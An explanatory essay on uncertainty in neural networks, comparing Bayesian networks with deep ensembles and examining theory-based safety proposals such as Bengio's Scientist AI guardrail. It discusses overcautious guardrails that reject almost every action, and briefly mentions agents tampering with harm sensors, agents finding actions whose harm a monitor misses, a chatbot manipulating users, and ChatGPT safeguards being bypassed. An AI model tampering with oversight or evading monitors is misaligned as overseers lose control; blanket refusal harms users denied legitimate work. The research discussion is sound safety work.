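# When cheap heuristics match principled methods, does theoretical grounding still matter for safety?

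## Background: two ways to measure how unsure a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A network that sorts photographs or medical scans into classes gives each class a probability, and developers usually treat the highest probability as the network's confidence. This confidence matters most when there is a fallback. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle-detection network is unsure, and a doctor should take over when a hospital's diagnostic network has low confidence. Neither fallback helps if the network is wrong but confident. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were more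 accurate than those of a decade earlier but tended to be overconfident.

Most work on measuring a neural network's uncertainty uses one of two approaches. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and the training data update that distribution according to the rules of probability. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of an ordinary network, each trained from a different random start.

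Bayesian neural networks and ensembles can score almost the same. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, trained both on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how well each method's confidence separated those photographs from the pictures in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the Bayesian network scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. A theory explains why the Bayesian network's confidence should be meaningful, while the ensemble was introduced as a practical method that worked. Someone choosing between them for the braking system must decide whether the theory matters when the scores are nearly equal.

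### Principled methods, heuristics and guarantees

A principled method is derived from stated assumptions, and the derivation shows what the method should achieve if those assumptions hold. A heuristic is a method people adopted because it worked in tests, without such a derivation at the time. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) reports that most of the field sees Bayesian networks as principled and ensembles as ad hoc, a view the paper disputes. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on predicting the energies of atomic structures. It calls the spread of an ensemble's predictions a practical but heuristic measure of uncertainty, even though the ensembles beat the Bayesian networks on most metrics. Both labels describe how a method came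 into use, so they can go out of date if someone finds a derivation years after the heuristic has spread.

Benchmark parity means that two methods score about equally on the same standard tests, and it always depends on the metric. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) collects results for Bayesian networks and ensembles, including results for a vision transformer (an image network) with 22 million weights. Both methods classified 77% of the test images correctly, so they were at parity on accuracy. But the average log probability they gave to the right label was −0.77 for the Bayesian network and −0.99 for the ensemble, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 46% against 37%.

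Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, including in cases nobody tested. Safety engineers write the justification down as an assurance case or safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes the case for a machine-learning component as covering only a defined operating context. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes two things a decision-maker needs from a safety case: a logically sound and complete argument, and a degree of belief in its conclusion, ideally as a probability. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), that belief depends on the validity of the inference and on confidence in each premise.

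A guarantee for a learning method has three parts: assumptions about the data and the world, a derivation of the guaranteed behaviour from those assumptions, and an implementation. The implementation is the computation that runs, and it has to be close enough to the one in the derivation for the guarantee to apply. Any of the three parts can fail while the other two hold.

For Bayesian networks, the core of the derivation is Bayes' rule, which is a theorem, so the problems come from the implementation and the assumptions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, wrote that the quality of a Bayesian network's uncertainty depends on how rough an approximation limited computing power requires, and on whether the prior, the distribution over weights before any data come in, is correct. A sound derivation can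 also prove less than its users suppose. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that a "Bayes optimal" action is optimal relative to the probabilities used to choose it. The optimality proof doesn't show that those probabilities match reality.

### How a Bayesian neural network works

Let w be the full list of weights and D the training data, a set of inputs with their correct labels. The designer first chooses a prior p(w), which says how plausible each setting of the weights is before training. The common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, mostly for convenience, because hardly anyone has real beliefs about individual weights. In *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) concede this but argue that every learning method contains some implicit prior, which the Bayesian approach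 at least makes explicit. Izmailov and colleagues tried three differently shaped priors on a task of sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and test accuracy varied only between 0.863 and 0.869. This leaves open how the choice of prior matters on inputs unlike the test set.

Next comes the likelihood p(D | w), the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data. For a classifier with independent examples, it is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct label of each example, so weights that fit the data well get a high likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

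p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over all possible weights under the prior. It makes the posterior add up to one.

Ordinary training takes a shortcut by looking for only the single most plausible setting of the weights, the one that maximises the numerator p(D | w) p(w). This is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Jospin and colleagues explain that engineers approximate it by training with a regularisation penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages large weights. Training this way discards every other setting, including those that fit the data nearly as well but would make quite different predictions on a new input.

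A Bayesian network keeps them all. To predict the label y of a new input x, it takes the prediction of every setting of the weights and averages them in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average. It is as confident as the individual predictions when all the plausible settings give the same answer, and it spreads its probability over several labels when they conflict.

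Nobody can compute this integral for a real network. It has no closed-form solution, and adding up the function on a grid of points quickly becomes infeasible as the number of weights grows. With ten grid values per weight, a network with ten weights needs ten billion points, and the 22-million-weight vision transformer needs a number of points written as a 1 followed by 22 million zeros. Each point would also take a pass over the whole training set. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes the same problem with numerical integration in high dimensions generally. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, estimate that practitioners can usually include only roughly 10 to 100 weight settings in the average. The posterior also has many separate regions of good weights, so a handful of points taken from one region may misrepresent the whole.

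Practitioners therefore approximate, and four methods come up again and again:

- Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and trains its means and widths to bring it as close as possible to the real posterior.
- The Laplace approximation starts from the MAP solution and fits one bell-shaped distribution around it, with a width that depends on how sharply the training loss curves there.
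- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at prediction time, runs it repeatedly and treats the varying outputs as draws from an approximate posterior.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle that slides over the landscape of the posterior, and records its positions as samples whose distribution converges on the true posterior if the simulation runs long enough.

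The variational, Laplace and dropout methods need little enough compute for ordinary use, but in their usual forms they describe one region of good weights and miss the rest. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), identifies this as a recurring reason such methods understate uncertainty. The guarantee is derived for an average over the posterior, but the implementation averages over something narrower.

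HMC follows the derivation most closely, but it takes a great deal of computation. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Izmailov and colleagues used 512 of Google's specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 small steps, and each step required a calculation over the full training set. The whole run needed as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training (an epoch is one pass through the data) and produced 720 usable samples. Izmailov and colleagues ran it to learn what the real posterior looks like, and they do not recommend HMC as a practical method.

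Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for sampling, report that newer samplers take about as long as the ordinary training run that supplies their starting point, whereas older ones took 10 or 100 times longer. Most applications so far involve networks with millions of weights. The newer samplers are faster partly because they omit the accept-or-reject correction that makes HMC exact in the long run. Sommer and Rügamer contend that the resulting error is small compared with the error from having too few samples. They may well be right, but this is an empirical claim about the implementation, so it can't be proved or disproved from Bayes' rule.

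### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed deep ensembles to avoid these problems. The training objective should be a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the network's predicted probabilities are the true ones. The usual objective for classifiers, the log probability of the correct label, already meets this condition. An engineer trains several copies of the network, five by default, each with different random initial weights and a different random order of training examples. An optional step, adversarial training, adds copies of the examples altered slightly to raise the network's error, so that predictions vary smoothly around the data.

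Every copy sees the full training set. Older ensemble methods gave each member a random resample of the data, but such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their results worse. The random starts and shuffling produced enough variety without it. The prediction of an ensemble of M networks is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

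p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wₘ)

where wₘ stands for the weights of network m. A Bayesian who has drawn M samples from a posterior does exactly the same sum. What differs is where the weights come from, and some researchers, Wilson and Izmailov among them, think the difference small enough to call the ensemble Bayesian.

The use of proper scoring rules in this recipe has a mathematical justification, but the averaging had none when the method appeared. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledged that it was not obvious when or why an ensemble of networks should give good uncertainty estimates. They recommended ensembles because they were simple and matched or beat the approximate Bayesian methods in their experiments.

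An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage. The training runs are independent, so a laboratory with enough machines can do them in parallel. For the largest models, one training run is already expensive, and needing five can rule out the method. Gillis and Trappenberg say that ensembles of five are common and that adding more networks brings diminishing returns.

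### Calibration and distribution shift

The usual test of a confidence figure is calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the network is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a classifier that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image in an evenly balanced set would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the classes apart.

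Expected calibration error turns the idea into one number. The evaluator sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights that match the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a network makes 900 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 93% of them right, and makes another 100 with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets half of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.02 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.033. The ECE is small even though average confidence is 15 points too high for a tenth of the predictions. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap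 in any bin, here 0.15. Both measures depend on how the evaluator draws the bins.

Calibration depends on both the network and the population of inputs. The formal definition takes the probability of being right over a particular joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the tests estimate it from a sample of that distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera system trained in sunshine is used in fog. Calibration measured on the old population is then not guaranteed to hold on the new one.

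Researchers simulate shift by altering test images. CIFAR-10-C, for example, applies blur, noise and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. In a harsher test, researchers show the network images from a different dataset, with none of the classes it has learned, and check whether its confidence drops. The comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, on which the Bayesian network and the ensemble nearly tied, is one such test.

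### What disagreement measures

A network can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that remains however much one learns, as when a scan is too blurred for anybody to read. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge and could be reduced with more data, as when a scan is sharp but shows a condition that was rare in the training set. A better scanner would help in the first case, and more labelled examples of the condition would help in the second. A single confidence figure doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present, but using several networks, either samples from a posterior or members of an ensemble, can help distinguish them.

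Suppose three networks classify an input that belongs to one of two classes, and they assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to the correct class. The average is 0.53. The standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is its entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its two-class maximum of 0.693 nats at p = 0.5. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum. The separate networks have entropies of 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33, which average 0.44. In the split that Gillis and Trappenberg describe as standard, this 0.44 counts as aleatoric, because it is the average uncertainty within the individual networks. The remaining 0.25 counts as epistemic, because it comes from disagreement between the networks. It equals the amount one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which network to believe.

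Other trios with the same average divide up differently:

| Probabilities from the three networks | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish these rows. In the bottom row, the networks all give roughly even odds. In the top row, two of them are confident in opposite directions, so at least one is badly wrong.

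Engineers treat disagreement as a warning because it tends to arise on inputs far from the training examples. Where examples are plentiful, every copy has had to fit them, so the copies end up with similar answers. Farther away, their different starting weights can lead to different guesses. High disagreement therefore suggests that the training data doesn't cover an input, which is when a system should brake or call the doctor. Some measurements support this. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a study of networks that predict human-readable concepts, the variance across an ensemble tracked the errors, while the aleatoric values were nearly the same for right and wrong predictions.

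Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the disagreement term only estimates the uncertainty that more data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off when the data are finite, as they always are. Gillis and Trappenberg relay the criticism that the entropy split registers very little disagreement when networks make different predictions but each has low confidence, as in the middle row of the table. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that estimators of this kind fall to near-random performance once the data contain more than trivial noise, and adopts a split of the variance instead. For the predictions 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the variance split gives a total of 0.25, with 0.14 within the networks and 0.11 between them. Disagreement therefore makes up 44% of the total, compared with 36% under the entropy split.

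No choice of formula helps when the networks agree on a mistake. Members of an ensemble usually share an architecture and a training set, so they can make the same mistake. If three networks each put 0.99 on the same wrong class, their disagreement is zero. Farris and colleagues note that ensembles sometimes give overconfident predictions in regions that the training data cover poorly, where measured uncertainty should be high.

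## The case that theory adds assurance tests cannot give

An ensemble whose members share a mistake can still score well on every test that doesn't expose the mistake. Researchers who want safety to rest on theory point to this weakness of testing. They argue that a theorem, by contrast, holds in every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, and that anyone can read and check those assumptions. Some theorems also let the designer choose how cautious the system will be by setting a quantity in advance, such as the acceptable chance of failure.

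Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher and Turing Award winner, is a leading defender of this view. He is also the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to put it into practice. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he conceded that nobody can guarantee that today's safety methods will fail. But he considers even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable, and by that standard a record of good behaviour so far isn't enough.

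### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. The paper's authors also argue that test results go out of date. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles on similar roads, but other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars.

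Under this proposal, developers supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier along with an AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the self-driving car, the world model would describe how vehicles and pedestrians move, the specification might limit the probability of a collision, and the verifier would calculate a bound on that probability for the car's braking policy. The most demanding form of evidence is a formal proof for all inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing power grows. The Bayesian proposals aim for these less demanding forms.

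One of their examples shows how a derivation can help people identify what to check. If two detectors each miss an obstacle at most once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it at most once in a million times. This simple calculation shows the engineer that the one-in-a-million figure depends on independence. If fog blinds both sensors, or if both detectors learned from the same photographs, the engineer can't rely on that figure.

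About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a better theory of civil engineering with bringing the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, and they offer this as a precedent. The comparison is suggestive, but materials and inspection also improved over the same period, so it can't show how much of the decline came from theory.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. Third, every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The third reply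 seems right, and it shows that testing does not rely on fewer assumptions than a world model does. Making an assumption explicit lets people investigate it, but does not make it more likely to be true.

### A more modest claim for Bayesian deep learning

*Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) argues for Bayesian methods without promising a bound on harm. It opens with an example from January 2024, in which two chatbots were asked whether "osmium tetroxide" was the correct name for the formula of sulfuric acid. Bing Chat said yes with 100% confidence, and LLAMA-2-70B with 90%. A system that could reliably measure its own uncertainty could have declined to answer.

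They list several advantages of Bayesian methods over methods that commit to one setting of the weights. Designers can put expert knowledge into the prior, which helps when data are scarce. A distribution over outcomes lets a decision-maker account for some errors being worse than others, or postpone a decision until more data arrive. Bayesian models can also represent data points that depend on one another across space and time. Averaging over several model structures reduces the damage if one is wrong.

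These are reasons to expect better decisions, and an engineer could test most of them. Supporters of ensembles can reply that an ensemble provides the same kind of uncertainty with less computation. Papamarkou and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether anyone can develop Bayesian methods that work at scale and outperform deep ensembles. A stronger result is needed to show that theory provides something a test can't.

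### Rejecting what any plausible theory forbids

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio notes that many theories can fit the same data. Ordinary training settles on one of them without ensuring that it is the right one, so the system can be confidently wrong in a new situation. Bengio proposes that the AI instead keep every theory with a high posterior probability and reject an action if any of them predicts major harm. If the true theory is among those kept and predicts major harm, the rule will reject the action.

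The rule also covers doubt about what counts as harm. In Bengio's proposal, the designers would describe harm in ordinary language, and the AI would keep considering all the reasonable interpretations. He doesn't want people to label thousands of harmful examples instead, because a network could fit the examples without learning the concept.

This differs from the Bayesian model average, in which an improbable theory has little influence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can go against that member. If the committee always acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true risk can't be higher than the estimate. But members are not equally credible, and with enough of them somebody will always predict disaster. The theorem therefore provides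 the rule the committee needs for deciding which members to ignore.

### Why the true theory stays in play

The theorem starts with a list of theories, finite or infinite, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. One of them, labelled i\*, is true, and its prior P(i\*) is above zero. Let Pₜ(i\*) be its posterior after t observations, and let

Wₜ = 1 / Pₜ(i\*)

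W is large when the evidence has turned against the truth. When the next observation z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ × m(z) / p\*(z)

where p\*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and m(z) is the average probability that all the theories gave to it, weighted by their current posteriors. To find the expected value of Wₜ₊₁, multiply each possible result by its true probability p\*(z) and add up. The p\*(z) cancels, which leaves Wₜ times the sum of m(z). Since m is a set of probabilities, that sum is at most 1, so W is never expected to rise. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.

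Suppose, for example, that the true theory gives a coin a 0.5 probability of heads, a rival theory gives it 0.9, and each theory has a prior of 0.5. W, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, then starts at 2. After a head, the posterior falls to 0.36 and W rises to 2.8. After a tail, the posterior rises to 0.83 and W falls to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected value of W after the flip is still 2, even though a head would mislead a Bayesian.

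The next step uses Ville's inequality (1939). If a supermartingale W is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most W₀ / L. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had a greater chance than W₀ / L of reaching L, an investor could buy at W₀, plan to sell at L and expect a profit, which is impossible because W is never expected to rise.

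Here W₀ = 1 / P(i\*). For a small failure probability δ, setting L = 1 / (δ P(i\*)) gives W₀ / L = δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs.

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the designer accepts δ = 0.05. W starts at 100, and the probability that it ever reaches 2,000 is at most 100 / 2,000, or 5%. The floor on the posterior is therefore 1 in 2,000, and a designer who wants this guarantee must consider theories with a posterior that low.

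The proof does not require the data to come from a fixed population, because each theory covers a whole sequence of observations and can include a change of weather or a new scanner halfway through. This is the theorem's main advantage for anyone worried about distribution shift, since calibration on a test set does not protect against it. But the theorem covers a shift only if the true theory in the list already describes it.

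### From the floor to a bound on harm

If the set of theories we keep includes the true one, the true probability of harm can't exceed the highest probability that any theory in the set assigns. The simplest rule is to keep every theory whose posterior is at least α, with α just below the floor. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a slightly wider set, comparing each theory's posterior with the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. Either way, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every moment.

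Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.1%, 1% and 80% respectively. The Bayesian average is about 0.3%, so a guardrail that rejects risks above 1% would allow the action. The cautious rule would reject it, because the least probable theory's posterior is above the floor of 0.0005 and the rule therefore assumes a risk of 80%.

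The rule can also protect the records of harm from tampering. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two theories. If α is small enough, both probably remain under consideration. If tampering with the sensors is also harmful under the theory about real harm, the system has a reason to avoid the first attempt at tampering.

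The designer chooses δ, but the floor also depends on the prior of the true theory:

| Prior of the true theory | δ | Floor on its posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 1 in 20 million |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.05 | about 4 in 10³² |

Nobody knows which theory is true, so the designer can't look up its prior and has to decide how low a prior the guarantee should cover. The bottom row matters because Bengio suggests treating theories as computer programs and halving the prior for each extra bit of length. A 100-bit program is about as long as twelve typed characters, and any realistic theory of the world would be far longer, so its prior would be far lower.

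### If the truth is not on the list

The theorem fails if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show this with a fair coin and two false theories. If one theory gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. From even odds, a lead of three heads gives odds of 729 to 1. As the tosses continue, heads and tails each take arbitrarily large leads, so the posterior swings for ever between near certainty in one false theory and in the other.

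Bengio's answer is to make the list of theories enormous. Programs can represent any computable function, so the list should contain the truth, or at least the best theory a human could conceive. A longer list makes it easier to believe the assumption that the truth is included, but it also spreads the prior over far more theories, which lowers the floor. It's therefore hard to get both a useful floor and a list that probably includes the truth.

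Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that in the simpler case, where observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to the truth, meaning those that predict the data best. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because a theory can predict ordinary days very well and still be wrong about a rare accident, which has little effect on the theory's overall fit.

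Dalrymple and colleagues propose quantifying uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. However, ε has to be estimated outside the proof, and there may be no good way to do that for a new kind of situation.

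### Caution that stops all action

The opposite worry is that some surviving theory will predict disaster whatever the system does. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested this in a small simulated game where they could compute every posterior exactly. An agent collected rewards by choosing among ten actions for up to 25 turns. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent began with 1,024 equally probable theories about which actions gave high rewards. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

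With α close to zero, the guardrail in this game rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it had no clear advantage over a guardrail that used the plain Bayesian average. Sometimes the agent died more and earned less, and sometimes the reverse. The guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires α below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little.

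The bound also applies to each action separately. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that if every action has a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is about 93%. A designer who wants to limit the risk over the whole game has to set a much lower limit for each turn, which makes the overcaution worse.

They list overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions. Another reply is that a guardrail has to be useful only where refusing to act does little harm. A diagnostic network can refer the patient to a doctor, which takes up the doctor's time, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe way to do nothing.

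*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post, argues that observation alone can't always distinguish cause from effect, so a system that never acts may never learn which causal theory is right, and systems that do experiment will outpace it. One commenter replied that causes usually come before effects and that people's descriptions of causes are usually correct, which already rules out some theories. Bengio accepts that observation has this limit and uses it to argue for keeping many theories instead of one. But if more observations can't eliminate a pessimistic causal theory, the guardrail will keep applying it, which makes overcaution harder to fix.

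### Approximating the posterior

In the game, the computer had only 1,024 theories to update. The exact posterior over all programs cannot be computed, so a real system would use a neural network to estimate it. Bengio distinguishes three ways the estimate can go wrong. The network may get the probabilities slightly wrong, which further training and wider safety margins can address. It may treat a bad theory as plausible, which only makes the system more cautious. Or it may miss a plausible theory, which is the serious error because that theory may be the one that predicts the harm.

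Missing theories are hard to detect. A developer can sample theories from the network and check them against the data, but the network will hardly ever produce a theory if it wrongly assigns that theory a tiny probability. Bengio suggests a separate search that explores unlikely theories. The network should also read the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that humans have missed too.

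Variational and Laplace approximations have the same weakness, since they usually capture only one region of good weights. Papamarkou and colleagues add the deeper criticism that these approximations can change when an engineer parameterizes the same network differently. A real probability distribution would not depend on that choice.

Bengio's main reply is that the error shrinks with computing power. Developers can train a larger network for longer without collecting more data, so the bound should become more accurate as computers improve. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that the network can estimate how reliable each answer is, so the system can reject questions it can't answer reliably. This helps only if those reliability estimates are accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Even if the network converges in the limit, we still don't know how close a particular network is today. Bengio,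 Cohen and colleagues leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to find actions whose harm the estimator misses.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a looser bound that is easier to compute. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted harm, divided by the floor. For the three theories above, the largest product is 0.00099 and the floor is 0.0005, so the bound on the probability is 1.98. This gives no information, because no probability can exceed 1. Computing the tighter bound requires the set of theories still under consideration, which is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

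### The safety argument for the Scientist AI

If the trained network can never match the posterior exactly, the kind of error it makes matters. Its mistakes could be scattered, or they could form a consistent pattern that hides danger. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second possibility. Its design, the Scientist AI, predicts but pursues no goals. An earlier proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), lists helping researchers build more capable AI safely among the system's uses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes it as a guardrail that would block harmful actions by other AI systems.

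The core of the design is the Predictor, a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the data record that the website said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat. The designers hope that it will learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm too far above what it would be if the system gave no answer.

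A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its use would raise the chance of the harm by more than a set limit, as judged by the exact posterior. The central theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all the bands, which is the probability the theorem bounds. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which gives no information.

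The argument therefore depends on R and C being small, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue but do not prove. For R, their reason is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the Predictor has to misjudge 100 important messages for each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. That caution is necessary because one network makes all 10,000 judgements. If it has learned that a certain style of manipulation is harmless, it can make the same error every time, and the share would then be far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

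The argument about C is that training contains no signal favouring dangerous Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. Bengio makes a similar argument in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, on the grounds that goal-directed predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all predictors. This reasoning is reasonable against deliberate selection but weaker against accidents, because training moves a network very far from its random starting point and nobody has measured what other properties come with a low loss. The theorem formally requires only that C be finite.

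The theorem has other unproved premises. The Predictor has to approach the posterior on the questions people ask in use and understand those questions as intended. The exact posterior, working behind the guardrail, has to be safe over a whole deployment, even though many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. Because the definition of danger uses the posterior, the theorem doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, human misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

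Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a way to test the claim about R. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starts, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that the claim is false, but finding none would not prove it, because the search could miss dangerous Predictors for the same reasons as any other test.

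## The case that tested performance is enough

Nobody can yet say how closely a large network approximates the exact posterior, so many practitioners put more trust in measured performance. They argue that a heuristic with good scores already provides most of the benefits expected from the principled method, and that the principled method would probably fail where the heuristic does. They don't usually claim that tests catch every problem.

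### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises his complaint that the field relies on more and more tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly.

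Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. Synced (2017) reports that he answered the day after the speech. His main argument was that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this order was normal because theorists like simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only when they have become important in practice.

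LeCun also gave an example from his own field. The training loss of a neural network is non-convex, meaning it can have many separate valleys, so nobody could prove that training would end in a good one. By his account, this led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, in favor of convex methods that came with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Given what neural networks have done since, the episode counts against requiring a proof before accepting a method.

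But this argument is about which methods to develop, not whether to trust one with a car's brakes. Steam engines were useful before thermodynamics was developed, but their boilers also exploded. Cryptography is a less favorable precedent for LeCun, because old ciphers looked secure to their users until somebody broke them. The Windows on Theory post is by a cryptography teacher who often says the field resembled alchemy until the work of Claude Shannon and of Diffie and Hellman gave it a mathematical footing.

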